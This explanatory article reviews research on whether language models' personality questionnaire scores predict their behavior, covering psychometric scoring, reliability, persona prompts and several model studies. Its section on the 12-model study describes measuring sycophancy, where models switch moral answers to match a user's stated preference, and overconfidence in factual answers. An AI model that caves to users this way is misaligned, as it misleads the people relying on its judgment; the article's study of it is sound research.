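# Whether questionnaire personality scores predict language model behavior

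## Traits, questionnaires and prediction

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can fill in personality questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people. Their answers often form a stable profile, which might be agreeable, curious and seldom anxious. Psychologists use such profiles to predict what people will do. Researchers now ask whether a language model's profile predicts its behavior, such as how it writes, whether it cooperates, what risks it takes, and how it advises users or acts as an agent.

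Questionnaires are attractive mainly because they take minutes, while observing a model's behavior across many settings takes a whole battery of tests. But the time saved is useful only if the answers predict the behavior, as Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. In an earlier study by much the same team, *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models both questionnaires and behavioral tasks, which record what a model chooses or writes rather than how it describes itself. The questionnaire scores did not consistently predict what the models did. A weak, absent or reversed relation between questionnaire scores and behavior is called a self-report–behavior gap. People have this gap too, so judging how serious it is in models requires some knowledge of psychology.

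### Traits and the Big Five

A trait is a lasting tendency to think, feel or act in a certain way. A talkative person talks more than most people do, over many occasions, and the description still applies while they are asleep. Everyday language has thousands of words for such tendencies. Most personality researchers group them under five broad headings, called the Big Five.

*Variation in social media sensitivity across people and contexts*, a study that measured the Big Five traits in its participants, gives typical descriptions of them. Extraverted people are gregarious, assertive and energetic. Agreeable people are trusting, altruistic and warm, and conscientious people are orderly, dutiful and self-disciplined. Neuroticism is a tendency toward anxiety, anger and low mood, and openness covers imagination, curiosity and an appreciation of art and variety. Each trait covers a wide range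 of behavior. Agreeableness, for example, includes how a person treats a stranger, a rival and a sick friend, and someone who is kind to one of them may not be kind to the others.

### From an answer to a score

A personality questionnaire measures a trait with a set of short statements, called items. The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP) is a public-domain collection of items, and its 50-item Big Five questionnaire has ten for each trait. It scores neuroticism in reverse, as emotional stability, and calls openness "Intellect/Imagination". Respondents rate how accurately each statement describes them on a five-point scale from "Very Inaccurate" to "Very Accurate". Psychologists call this kind of graded scale a Likert scale.

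One of the agreeableness items reads "Am interested in people". Under IPIP's scoring rule, answers to this item score from 1 point for "Very Inaccurate" to 5 for "Very Accurate". Another item reads "Feel little concern for others". Agreeing with it indicates lower agreeableness, so the item is reverse-keyed. Its score is 6 minus the answer, so "Very Inaccurate" scores 5 points and "Very Accurate" scores 1. A respondent who answers 4 to the first item and 2 to the second therefore gets 4 + (6 − 2) = 8 points out of a possible 10. The trait score is the sum over all ten items and lies between 10 and 50. Some questionnaires use the average instead, which changes only the units.

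Reverse-keyed items protect against respondents who agree with whatever they read. Six of the ten agreeableness items are positively keyed and four are reversed, so someone who marks "Very Accurate" on every item scores 6 × 5 + 4 × 1 = 34, not 50. That is still a little above the midpoint of 30 because positive items outnumber reversed ones. Reverse-keying doesn't protect against respondents who want to look good, because they will claim to be interested in people, deny having little concern for them, and get full marks on both items. This matters for language models because they, like people, shade their answers toward what is socially desirable, according to earlier findings cited by Kocielnik and colleagues.

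### Putting the questions to a model

To test a model, a researcher puts the instructions and an item into a prompt, asks for a rating on the scale, and applies the same scoring key. The result is a self-report score, a trait score computed from the model's own answers. IPIP's sample instructions ask respondents to compare themselves with people they know of the same sex and roughly the same age, and it is unclear how a language model could do this. Researchers adapt the wording, and the resulting score primarily describes the text a model produces when asked about itself.

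A model may also answer the same item differently on different runs, because its output is partly random. Han and colleagues therefore collected 27 answers to each item of the Big Five Inventory, another standard questionnaire. They used three system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and three temperatures (the setting that controls how random the output is), and repeated each combination three times. The average of the answers gives a profile, and their spread shows how stable that profile is.

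Researchers then give the model the behavioral task either in the same conversation or in a new one. In the same conversation, the model can read its questionnaire answers while it acts, and may match its behavior to them only because they are there. A new conversation prevents this because it contains no record of the questionnaire. Kocielnik and colleagues regard separate conversations as the test that matters for practical use, where a model's statements about itself and its later actions seldom occur in the same conversation.

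### Native and induced personality

A model's native personality is the profile it shows when nobody has assigned it a character. It comes from training, apparently most of all from the later stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. An induced personality is a profile that someone produces on purpose, by any of several methods.

A persona prompt is an instruction that tells a model which character or traits to adopt. Kocielnik and colleagues, for instance, used 30 short character descriptions chosen to differ in demographic background, occupation and personality.

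Fine-tuning trains a model further on more examples, such as conversations in which one speaker is consistently warm. This changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its output, so the new personality profile doesn't require instructions in the prompt.

Activation steering adds a fixed direction to the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. It does not change the weights. The researcher looks for a direction associated with the trait and chooses how strongly to add it.

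Native and induced profiles pose different problems for predicting behavior. Native scores may differ very little, especially between runs of one model, and small differences are hard to relate to differences in behavior. Researchers can make induced scores differ as widely as they like, but when a model told to be agreeable describes itself as agreeable and then acts agreeably, it may only have followed the same instruction twice. The score would still predict the behavior, but it would add little to what the researcher already knew from the prompt.

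### Correlation and predictive validity

*The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook chapter published by W. W. Norton, holds that the definitive test of a trait's usefulness is whether a person's score can be used to predict what the person will do. The usual measure of predictive success is the correlation coefficient, r. To compute it, one expresses each score and each amount of behavior as a distance from its average in standard deviations, multiplies the two numbers for each case, and averages the products. The result lies between −1 and +1. It is positive when higher scores go with more of the behavior, negative when they go with less, and near zero when there is little or no straight-line relationship between the two.

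In human research each case is a person, but in research on language models a case may be a whole model, a model under a particular combination of temperature and system prompt, or a model in a particular persona. A correlation found across models may not hold within any single model.

Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts separately measured behavior, and researchers usually report it as a correlation. These correlations represent more predictive accuracy than their size suggests. In the review *Persons, behaviors and situations*, Funder (2009) notes that correlations of .30 to .40 are enough to get a two-way prediction right 65 to 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The accuracy is 50 percent plus half the correlation expressed as a percentage, so a correlation of .20 gives 60 percent.

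### Reliability and the attenuation formula

A correlation also depends on how well each side is measured. Reliability is how far a measure gives the same result when someone repeats it. Dang, King and Inzlicht (2020), in *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?*, write it as a fraction:

reliability = variance between individuals ÷ (variance between individuals + error variance)

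A measure can therefore be unreliable because it is noisy or because the individuals hardly differ. Dang and colleagues illustrate the second case with the Stroop task, in which people name the color of the ink a word is printed in. Nearly everyone slows down when the word GREEN appears in red, so the effect is robust but the task is poor at telling people apart. A task on which every language model gives almost the same response would likewise be poor at telling models apart, even if the response were striking.

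Unreliability weakens, or attenuates, the correlation that a researcher can observe:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of score × reliability of behavior)

Suppose that the true correlation between a trait and a behavior is .30, and that the reliability is .9 for the questionnaire and .4 for the behavioral task. The square root of the product of the reliabilities is √(.9 × .4) = .6, so the observed correlation will be about .30 × .6 = .18. This is two fifths lower than the true correlation, mostly because of the task's low reliability.

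Questionnaires and tasks given to people can realistically differ this much in reliability. In *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery*, Eisenberg and colleagues (2019) gave 522 people 22 questionnaires and 37 behavioral tasks, and had 150 of them take everything again. Retest reliability was high for the questionnaires but not for the tasks. With the example's reliabilities of .9 and .4, even a perfect relation would produce an observed correlation of only .60.

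Psychologists disagree about whether to run the formula backwards, dividing the observed correlation by .6 to recover the true one. According to a chapter on the Personality Project website, Schmidt and Hunter listed 26 ways in which failing to correct for measurement error hampers research, while Borsboom and Mellenbergh argued that corrections based on the classical measures of reliability are a mistake. The correction also doesn't always raise the correlation much. Dang and colleagues report that some behavioral tasks are reliable but still barely correlate with questionnaires, and they suggest that the two measure different things. A task typically records the best that people can do in one odd and highly structured situation, while questionnaire answers describe what they usually do in ordinary life. For example, people with callous or manipulative traits seem able to empathize but not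 inclined to, since they do about as well as others on reliable tests of empathy but describe themselves as much less empathetic.

By the same formula, unreliable measurement shrinks a correlation toward zero but does not reverse its sign. If a study finds that language models with higher agreeableness scores behave less agreeably, chance, a real negative relationship, or a task that measures something other than agreeableness might explain the result, but noisy measurement alone would not.

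### The human yardstick

How good are trait scores at predicting what people do? The best-known answer came from the psychologist Walter Mischel, whose 1968 book *Personality and Assessment* started a long dispute over whether broad traits explain much behavior at all. Mischel coined the phrase "personality coefficient" for the correlation that kept turning up whenever researchers compared a questionnaire score with something other than another questionnaire. As Funder quotes the passage, it lay between .20 and .30. Other critics later raised the supposed upper limit to .40. Kocielnik and colleagues, who also cite Mischel, use a stricter figure and say that correlations between broad traits and specific behaviors rarely exceed about .20. That is lower than Mischel's own range, but it fits the more recent evidence on laboratory tasks. Across self-control, emotional intelligence, empathy, risk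 preference and creativity, Dang and colleagues found average correlations between self-reports and behavioral measures of 0 to .20. (Stated intentions to do one specific thing predict it better, at about .47.)

Part of the reason is that behavior varies so much from one situation to the next. Mischel (2004), in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, describes early work by Theodore Newcomb, who had daily records of behavior such as how much of the time a boy talked at the table or played alone. The average correlation across situations was about .14. That figure compares behavior with behavior and involves no questionnaire. We can hardly expect a trait score to predict one act well when the same person's other acts predict it so poorly.

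Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that psychologists had been looking at too few acts. Mood, company and chance affect what a person does on any one occasion, but their effects tend to cancel out over many occasions. Epstein showed that several kinds of response became more reliable when averaged over more occasions. In *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, Diener and Larsen (1984) found the same pattern in 42 people over 3,512 occasions. Single responses were rarely consistent, but averages were highly consistent.

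A standard formula gives the size of the gain. If one occasion has reliability R, the average of k comparable occasions has reliability kR ÷ (1 + (k − 1)R). For the behavioral task with a reliability of .4, ten occasions give 4 ÷ 4.6, or about .87. With the questionnaire still at .9, the observed correlation rises from .18 to about .27, close to the true value of .30. Averaging over different situations can raise the correlation further, because the result is closer to the general tendency that a broad trait is supposed to describe.

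Repeating a prompt is easy with a language model, but running the same prompt a hundred times removes only the randomness of the output. Any effects peculiar to that prompt remain, so repetition is a much weaker remedy than Epstein's, which calls for many different situations.

A correlation of .20 between a Big Five score and a single behavioral task would be about as strong as psychologists find in people. A study of 12 language models could easily miss it, because the standard error of the correlation would be roughly .3, larger than the effect itself. Han and colleagues therefore also checked whether the direction of each relationship between trait and behavior in models matched the direction expected from human studies. Studies of language models differ a good deal in their questionnaires, tasks and statistics, but they all test whether a higher score goes with more of the behavior.

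## Posts, stories and conversations written in character

The strongest evidence that questionnaire scores track behavior comes from what models write. When a persona prompt tells a model to be extraverted, both its questionnaire answers and the posts it writes become more extraverted. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) measured both changes in the same models and found a closer link between answers and posts than psychologists find in people. The peer-reviewed version appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*.

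### Setting a trait by degrees

Many persona prompts only turn a trait on or off. Serapio-García and colleagues wrote prompts that set one Big Five trait to one of nine levels and left the other four unspecified. They started from adjective pairs that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had used to mark the Big Five, such as "silent" and "talkative" for extraversion, and extended the list to 104 adjectives. Qualifiers such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely" set the strength, from extremely low at level 1 to extremely high at level 9. The researchers combined each of the 45 resulting profiles with 50 short biographies, which had lines like "I like to remodel homes", to make 2,250 prompts.

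They then gave the models the IPIP-NEO, a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, one item at a time so that no answer could influence the next. For each item, they took whichever of the five possible ratings the model assigned the highest probability, rather than having it write an answer. In eleven of the twelve models they tested this way, the prompted level and the questionnaire score had an average rank correlation of at least .80. (A rank correlation compares the order of the cases and ignores the distances between them.) Between the lowest and highest settings, the typical score of Flan-PaLM 540B, a large Google model, moved by 3.67 points out of a possible 4. The typical score of the much smaller Mistral 7B Instruct moved by 0.78.

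For the behavioral task, the largest model from each of four families wrote social media status updates, up to 1.125 million of them, from the same 2,250 profiles. The writing prompts contained no questionnaire items. A research tool called Apply Magic Sauce then estimated personality from the posts. The questionnaire scores correlated with these estimates at .67 on average across traits and models. The corresponding figure for people is .38, and all four models exceeded it.

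Serapio-García and colleagues also correlated the ratings of the posts with the level that the prompt had asked for:

| Trait | Flan-PaLM 540B | Llama 2-Chat 70B | Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .76 | .85 | .84 | .83 |
| Agreeableness | .77 | .79 | .84 | .89 |
| Conscientiousness | .68 | .72 | .77 | .81 |
| Neuroticism | .72 | .77 | .77 | .74 |
| Openness | .47 | .76 | .84 | .82 |

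All of these correlations are strong except the one for openness in Flan-PaLM. The models can express every trait, evidently at intermediate levels as well as at the extremes.

The comparison with people is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose how much the models' personalities would differ. Few people are extremely talkative or extremely silent, while the prompts covered the whole range evenly for the trait they targeted. A wider spread raises a correlation even when the underlying relation stays the same. If the spread of a trait grows by a factor k, and the slope and the scatter around it do not change, then

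new r = k × r ÷ √(1 − r² + k² × r²)

With r = .38 and k = 2.2, the new correlation is .67, so people whose personalities varied a little over twice as much as usual would match the models' correlation. The formula can't show that spread explains the whole difference, but it does show that .67 and .38 don't measure the same thing.

### One prompt behind both measurements

Serapio-García and colleagues first checked the personality questionnaire against 11 other questionnaires. Because questionnaires may agree only because a model fills them all in the same way, they also compared the scores with posts the model wrote. Posts avoid that problem, but the same prompt shaped both the questionnaire answers and the posts, a problem that affects induced scores in general.

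Some arithmetic shows how much of the result this could explain. Suppose that the score and the posts both depend on the prompted level and have nothing else in common. The correlation between them should then be the product of their correlations with the prompt:

r(score, posts) = r(score, prompt) × r(prompt, posts)

The first factor was at least .80 in nearly all models, and the second averaged between .68 and .82, depending on the model. Their product therefore lies between .54 and .82, and the observed .67 is well inside that range. The calculation is rough because the .67 covers all 2,250 prompts, while the other figures cover only those that targeted the relevant trait. Still, the .67 could arise even if the questionnaire added no information beyond what is in the prompt.

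A better test would hold the prompted level fixed and check whether, among the 50 profiles set to "very" agreeable, those with slightly higher agreeableness scores also write slightly more agreeable posts. If they do, the score predicts something about the posts that the adjective alone doesn't. Even then, the biography might explain both the higher scores and the more agreeable posts, since a line about working in an animal shelter could make a character kinder in both. Serapio-García and colleagues released their data, so other researchers could run this analysis.

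*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, accurately reports the result as showing that self-reported traits "after such steering" can predict performance on later tasks. The qualifier is easy to miss in a summary, and it limits the finding to induced personality. Whether a model's native personality predicts its behavior needs a separate test.

It is also unclear what the rating tool detected. When the prompt called for extreme neuroticism, Flan-PaLM's posts were full of words like "depressed", "stressed" and "nervous", which are similar to the adjectives that set the trait. A model could produce such posts by repeating its instructions in the first person. The result would be more interesting if the trait came through when the model was not allowed to name it.

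### Stories that may not name the trait

In an early experiment reported in *PersonaLLM*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that they were characters who were either high or low on each of five traits, such as extroverted or introverted, and agreeable or antagonistic. They created ten personas for each of the 32 possible combinations, or 320 per model. The personas each filled in the 44-item Big Five Inventory and then wrote an 800-word personal story, in which they were told not to mention their personality traits.

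The questionnaire scores separated the high and low personas almost completely. For GPT-4, the gap between the two groups' averages ranged from 4.2 standard deviations for agreeableness to 6.3 for openness. Psychologists usually call a gap of 0.8 large. Although the models were instructed not to name personality traits in their stories, GPT-3.5 did so in nearly 97 percent of them and GPT-4 in 32 percent.

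Jiang and colleagues counted words in the stories with LIWC, a program that sorts vocabulary into psychological categories, and compared the results with essays by 2,467 people who had also described their own personalities. In both, neurotic writers used more words about anxiety and agreeable writers wrote less about conflict. In the human essays, conscientiousness was associated with 31 word categories. GPT-4's stories reproduced 11 of these associations and GPT-3.5's reproduced one. Conscientious personas also wrote a lot about achievement, which conscientious people in the comparison group did not. The essays and stories answered different prompts, so a perfect match was never possible, but the emphasis on achievement seems to come from a stereotype of conscientious people.

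The researchers tested whether people could recognize the traits in 32 of GPT-4's stories, one for each combination of traits and all free of explicit trait words. Five people read each story. Individual readers judged extraversion correctly 68 percent of the time and agreeableness 51 percent, and were close to chance on the other three traits. Majority votes were more accurate, at 84 percent for extraversion and 69 percent for agreeableness, as Epstein's work on averaging would suggest. GPT-4, reading the same stories, judged extraversion correctly 97 percent of the time.

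The readers' ratings also correlated with the self-report scores, at .64 for extraversion, .33 for agreeableness, and between .22 and .26 for conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. When readers knew that an AI had written the stories, the correlation for extraversion fell to .42 and the one for openness was no longer significant. These correlations are modest for personas that scored several standard deviations apart on the questionnaire. The shared prompt therefore doesn't guarantee a strong correlation. It produced one when software rated hundreds of posts per profile, but mostly didn't when people read a single story.

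Newer models can express much finer differences in personality in what they write, at least when the prompt is long. *Stories of Your Life as Others* (Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic, 2026) began with 290 real people who had filled in the HEXACO-60, a questionnaire that covers six traits, including honesty-humility. Claude Opus 4.6 turned each person's answers into a character description of about 1,000 words. GPT-4.1 then played the character in a 24-turn interview about its life, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 read only the interview and filled in the HEXACO-60 for the character.

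The recovered scores correlated with the real people's scores at .75 on average, ranging from .68 for conscientiousness to .83 for extraversion. When people take a longer version of the questionnaire twice, 13 days apart, their two sets of scores correlate at about .89. The result barely changed when Wigler and colleagues used other leading models as writers and scorers. A search of some 2.3 million words found no near-verbatim copies of questionnaire items, so copying doesn't explain the result. Other models were also given an interview and five personality descriptions stripped of biography. They picked the right description 79 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance, so the result didn't rest on biographical details alone.

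The model that played the character wrote impressively, but it never described itself on a questionnaire. The scores came from the 290 people and reached the model through its prompt. When Sonnet scored the character descriptions directly, without the interview, it reached .88, so the interview lost some of the information in the prompt and could not add any about the person. Wigler and colleagues likewise say that recovery rates reflect "encoding fidelity", and they decline to compare them with the correlations of .37 to .53 that other researchers have obtained from real people's writing.

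They also found that nine of ten features of the interviews, such as warmth, humor and dominance, correlated with the same features in the real participants' recorded conversations. The interviews and conversations were not fully independent, though, because the model that wrote the character descriptions had received biographical facts from those conversations. This weakens the correlations as evidence of behavior outside the prompt.

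*The Personality Illusion*, the study of 12 models described above, found that persona prompts changed questionnaire answers more than behavior. Wigler and colleagues point out that its personas were one sentence long, and suggest that the gap may come from short prompts rather than a fixed limit of the models. Their own experiment makes this plausible for storytelling, but does not show whether a thousand-word persona would also change how a model carries out a task.

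### Chatbots with a job to do

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM “Self-report”?*, built 500 chatbots on GPT-4o and gave each chatbot one of five tasks: interviewing a job applicant, helping with a crisis at work, comforting someone in distress, planning a trip or teaching a complex topic. Each chatbot's prompt also made it "extremely" high or low on one trait, using five adjectives drawn at random from the list that Serapio-García and colleagues had compiled. 500 people each talked to one chatbot and rated its personality on a 15-item Big Five scale. The task and questionnaires together took 10 to 15 minutes. The chatbots rated themselves on the same scale and two longer ones.

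The chatbots' self-reported scores on the three questionnaires correlated with each other at .85 or more on average, and the high and low groups scored near opposite ends of the scale. The scores correlated less strongly with the human ratings, averaging .58 for agreeableness, .33 for neuroticism, .25 for conscientiousness, .23 for openness and .20 for extraversion across the three questionnaires.

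The task made a large difference, except for agreeableness:

| Task | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job interview | .19 | .54 | .28 | .31 | .19 |
| Public service | .40 | .58 | .47 | .30 | .25 |
| Social support | .03 | .58 | −.03 | .13 | .15 |
| Travel planning | .28 | .60 | .39 | .49 | .33 |
| Guided learning | .05 | .56 | .03 | .34 | .14 |

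The five overall correlations average about .32. Zou and colleagues call the agreement poor, yet they also cite a meta-analysis in which people's self-descriptions correlated with other people's descriptions of them at only .36. By this measure, the chatbots did almost as well as humans. Unlike the humans, though, a fifth of the chatbots had been instructed to be extremely high or low on any given trait, which should have made them easier to tell apart.

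Some of the weakness must come from noise. Each chatbot had a single rater, and a stranger's impression after one short conversation is not very reliable, which attenuates every correlation. But ratings collected the same way matched the agreeableness scores fairly well, so noise is unlikely to be the main reason extraversion did so much worse.

The group averages show the same pattern. In the social support task, chatbots set to high conscientiousness rated themselves 4.47 out of 5 and those set to low rated themselves 1.10, but the people who talked to them rated the two groups 3.93 and 3.97, respectively. With ten chatbots in each group and ratings that varied by about one point, chance could hide a true difference of most of a point, but could hardly hide one of more than three points. Similarly, chatbots told to be extremely neurotic rated themselves above 4.7 for neuroticism in every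 task, while people's average ratings of them ranged from 2.27 to 3.10, around or below the midpoint. A GPT-4o chatbot that describes itself as highly neurotic on a questionnaire apparently still comes across as fairly calm when helping a user.

Zou and colleagues suggest that which traits show depends on the task. An antagonistic chatbot is unpleasant in any task, but a disorganized one may have few chances to show it while listening to someone's troubles. Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, found a compatible pattern when they used identical persona prompts in four kinds of conversation between two AI agents. Trait differences, as judged by a language model, were clearest in small talk and joint planning, and weaker in negotiation and in comforting a distressed partner. Status updates and life stories are closer to small talk. Like a questionnaire,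 they get a character to talk about itself, which may be one reason the text studies found such strong correlations.

Zou and colleagues also asked whether the scores predicted how much people liked using the chatbot. The chatbot's self-reported scores hardly did, with the strongest of 25 correlations at .19. Users' ratings of the chatbot's personality did far better, reaching .76 for conscientiousness in travel planning. The .76 is probably inflated, because the same person rated the chatbot's personality and the experience in one sitting, and someone who enjoyed the conversation may have rated both generously. The self-report correlations don't have this problem, because the user didn't supply the personality scores.

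### The uses of an induced score

Questionnaire scores collected under a persona prompt at least show whether the prompt had an effect. If a model's answers barely change when the prompt goes from "extremely" low to "extremely" high on a trait, as with Mistral 7B Instruct, there is little reason to expect a controlled change in its writing. The check is also cheap, since Zou and colleagues spent $37.41 on the self-reports, compared with $1,091.57 on the human study. Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because their chatbots passed easily, yet users could barely detect many of the intended traits.

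A score can also be useful to someone who cannot see the prompt. If a company keeps its chatbot's persona prompt secret, an outsider who gives the chatbot a questionnaire may learn roughly what the prompt says, and so something about how the chatbot will write. The outsider would still have to know which traits show when the chatbot is doing its job. Going by the figures from Zou and colleagues, a low agreeableness score would be a useful warning about any of their five kinds of chatbot, but a tutor's extraversion score, with a correlation of .05, would be almost no guide to how students see it.

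## Big Five scores against five measures of behavior

Questionnaire scores predict behavior much less well in tasks that don't invite a character to talk about itself, such as playing a card game or rating one's confidence in a trivia answer, than in writing posts and life stories. The main evidence is a 12-model study that Han and colleagues presented at a workshop in 2025 and then, with the same abstract, at the 2026 meeting of ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

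All 12 models had gone through instruction tuning, part of the training that produces an assistant. Six were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, and six were large, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. Han and colleagues compared the small models with their versions from before tuning. The tuned versions scored higher on openness and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism, and their answers varied less on five of the six traits in the study. Native personality scores should be most likely to predict behavior in models with profiles this stable.

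A separate questionnaire measures the sixth trait, self-regulation, which is the ability to control impulses and work toward goals. The model had to answer each item on that questionnaire and on the Big Five Inventory with a single number from 1 ("Disagree strongly") to 5 ("Agree strongly").

Each model did the tasks in 27 runs, with the same mix of temperatures and system prompts as for the questionnaires. The three system prompts were an empty prompt, "You are a helpful assistant" and "Respond to instructions". The questionnaires and tasks ran in separate sessions. Kocielnik and colleagues point out that only the matching settings linked a set of trait scores to a model's behavior on the tasks.

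### The five measures

The Columbia Card Task measures risk-taking. The prompt describes 32 face-down cards, including the number and value of the good and bad ones, and the model answers with the number of cards to turn over. Good cards add points, while the first bad card subtracts points and ends the game. The model's answer, from 0 to 32, is its risk score.

The prompt also tells the model to maximize its points, which makes the score ambiguous. Suppose that one card is bad, each good card pays 10 points and the bad card costs 250. If a model has decided on k cards, adding one more changes its expected total by

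(10 × (31 − k) − 250) ÷ 32

The expected gain from turning over another card is positive for the first six cards, zero for the seventh and negative after that. A model that turns over six cards may be cautious or may have calculated the expected gain, while one that turns over 20 may be a risk-taker or bad at probability.

The test of social bias adapts the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair groups with pleasant or unpleasant words. Reaction times mean little for a language model, so this version uses its choices instead. The model receives a list of words such as "peace", "violence", "joy" and "hatred", and must write "Black" or "White" after each one. Other prompts use other pairs of groups. The score runs from −1 to +1, with 0 for no preference. The instructions don't allow a neutral answer, so even a model that would never make such an association unprompted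 has to make one or break the format.

Two measures of honesty come from a single quiz. The model answers a factual question in one word and rates its confidence from 0 to 10. It is then shown the question and its answer and rates its confidence a second time. Half of the questions contain invented entities, which should make a well-calibrated model less confident. "Epistemic honesty" is how closely the first rating matches the model's accuracy. If a model's average confidence is 9 out of 10 and 70 percent of its answers are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. "Self-reflective honesty" is how closely the two ratings match each other.

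These are unusual senses of honesty, because neither depends on whether the model says things it has reason to believe are false. A model loses points for epistemic honesty if it overrates its knowledge, and it gets full marks for self-reflection if it always answers 10, no matter how often it is wrong.

The sycophancy test was inspired by 1950s experiments in which the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to judge the lengths of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. Many went along with the group. In the version for language models, the model answers a moral dilemma with "yes" or "no", then sees the dilemma again with a user who prefers the opposite answer and calls it more ethical. The score is the percentage of dilemmas on which the model switches to the user's answer.

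Unlike Asch's line comparisons, these dilemmas have no right answer, so a switch isn't clearly a mistake. Some switches may also be due to chance, because a model that is about equally likely to give either answer could answer differently on two tries even without a message from a user.

### Scoring agreement with people

Han and colleagues used research on people to predict the direction of each link between a trait and a behavior. In the table below, the first sign in each cell is the predicted direction, and the second is the direction they found when they pooled all 12 models. A question mark means the human evidence is mixed, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result (p < .05). A higher score always means more of the behavior in the column heading.

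| Trait | Risk-taking | Stereotyping | Inconsistent confidence | Overconfidence | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | + / − | − / −* | − / − | − / + | − / −* |
| Conscientiousness | − / + | − / − | − / + | − / +* | ? / −* |
| Extraversion | + / − | + / + | − / − | + / + | + / + |
| Agreeableness | − / − | − / + | − / −* | − / − | + / + |
| Neuroticism | ? / − | + / + | + / −* | + / + | + / −* |
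| Self-regulation | − / + | − / 0* | − / − | − / −* | + / − |

(The 0 stands for a coefficient that rounds to zero.)

In this pooled analysis, the results matched 16 of the 28 predictions. Among the significant results, four were in the same direction as in humans and three were in the opposite direction. Higher openness was associated with less sycophancy, as predicted. Higher neuroticism was also associated with less sycophancy, although anxious people are thought to seek approval more.

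Some of the predictions are shaky. Han and colleagues expect agreeable and extraverted people to be more sycophantic partly because of studies of how applicants present themselves in job interviews. A job interview is very different from a yes-or-no question about a moral dilemma, and people who took these same tests might not match all the predictions either.

The main results come from separate regressions for each model and task, which estimate how much the behavior changes as a trait score rises. The regressions allow average behavior to differ between temperatures and between system prompts. A coefficient counts as a match if it has the same sign as in people, whatever its size. If a trait and a behavior are unrelated, the estimated coefficient is equally likely to be positive or negative, so about 50 percent of the signs will match by chance.

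About 24 percent of the links between traits and tasks were significant, and 52 percent of those were in the same direction as in humans. The percentages for the individual traits are consistent with 84 significant links out of 350, of which 44 matched the human direction, only two more than the 42 expected by chance.

Of the links tested, 24 percent were significant, well above the 5 percent expected by chance. This suggests that the scores carry some information about behavior in some models, although human psychology doesn't help predict the direction of the links. The result may overstate how informative the scores are, because a single model's scores differ only from run to run and that variation may be mostly noise.

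Agreeableness did best of the six traits, with 12 matches among 16 significant links, and neuroticism did worst, with 3 among 10. A fair coin gives at least 12 heads in 16 tosses about 4 percent of the time, so one result like that among six traits isn't very surprising.

### The exceptions among large models

Counting all links, significant or not, most models matched the human directions about half of the time. GPT-4o matched 19 of the 28 predictions (68 percent) and Qwen3-235B matched 23 (82 percent). The 28 signs are not independent, because tuned models that describe themselves as more conscientious also tend to describe themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic. One accidental link to a task can therefore produce several matches at once. This makes luck a more plausible explanation for Qwen3-235B's result than it would be if the signs were independent coin tosses. In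 that case, 23 or more matches would turn up about once in 2,200 tries, which would make luck unlikely even with 12 models in the study.

A match also counts the same whether the relationship is strong or negligible. Kocielnik and colleagues later retested a 235-billion-weight Qwen model as one of 11 models, using Big Five scores and four similar tasks. Its average correlation in the expected direction was only about .08. Across all 11 models, three of 88 correlations were significant, when about four would be expected by chance, and only one of the three had the expected sign. The results were this weak even though the models could see their questionnaire answers while doing the tasks. A version with separate sessions was no more successful.

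So Qwen's 82 percent is weak evidence that its scores are useful. It is also closer to a human result than it might seem. Han and colleagues plot every percentage with a "gap to 100%", but a sample of people would have a gap too. If the true correlation between a trait and a task is .20, about as high as psychologists usually find, an estimate from 27 cases has a standard error of about .2 and will have the right sign roughly 84 percent of the time. If the true correlation is .10, that falls to about 69 percent. A model whose runs followed human patterns as closely as people do would therefore score around 70 to 85 percent on this measure, which is roughly where GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B score. The average over the six traits, about 54 percent, is well below that.

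Pooling the models also hides a difference between small and large ones. Higher agreeableness went with less sycophancy among the six small models and more among the six large ones. Both results were significant, but they almost cancelled out in the pooled analysis. In the large models, higher agreeableness also went with less overconfidence and more consistent confidence ratings. These results were significant too, and again matched what is expected from people.

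This is the most promising exception in the data, and it fits Zou and colleagues' finding that users could detect agreeableness in a chatbot better than any other trait. But it was picked out of dozens of patterns after the fact, and it may reflect only a few differences among six models.

### Agreeable and disciplined personas

Scores vary far more across persona prompts than across repeated runs. Han and colleagues tried an agreeable persona, which should increase sycophancy, and a self-regulated one, which should reduce risk-taking. They chose these two behaviors because their results for them without persona prompts had differed most from what is known about people.

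One version of the agreeable persona was "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate." Other versions were instructions to match a first-person description or to adopt the traits as an identity. Each of these three kinds of prompt was used with three sets of adjectives, such as disciplined, persistent and goal-oriented for the self-regulated persona.

Han and colleagues then used logistic regression to compare runs that had the persona with runs that had an ordinary system prompt. For self-reported agreeableness, the coefficient β was between about 3.6 and 4.4, depending on the kind of prompt. For sycophancy, it was between −0.05 and 0.32 and was significant for only some prompt wordings. The results for the self-regulated persona were similar. β was between 2.2 and 2.9 for self-reported self-regulation, and between −0.14 and 0.20 for risk-taking, where it was never significant.

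It would be natural to read these numbers as the amount by which the persona raised each score. They are something else. As Han and colleagues explain on the project's website, the regression predicts the persona condition from the scores:

log odds that the run had the persona = constant + β × score + controls

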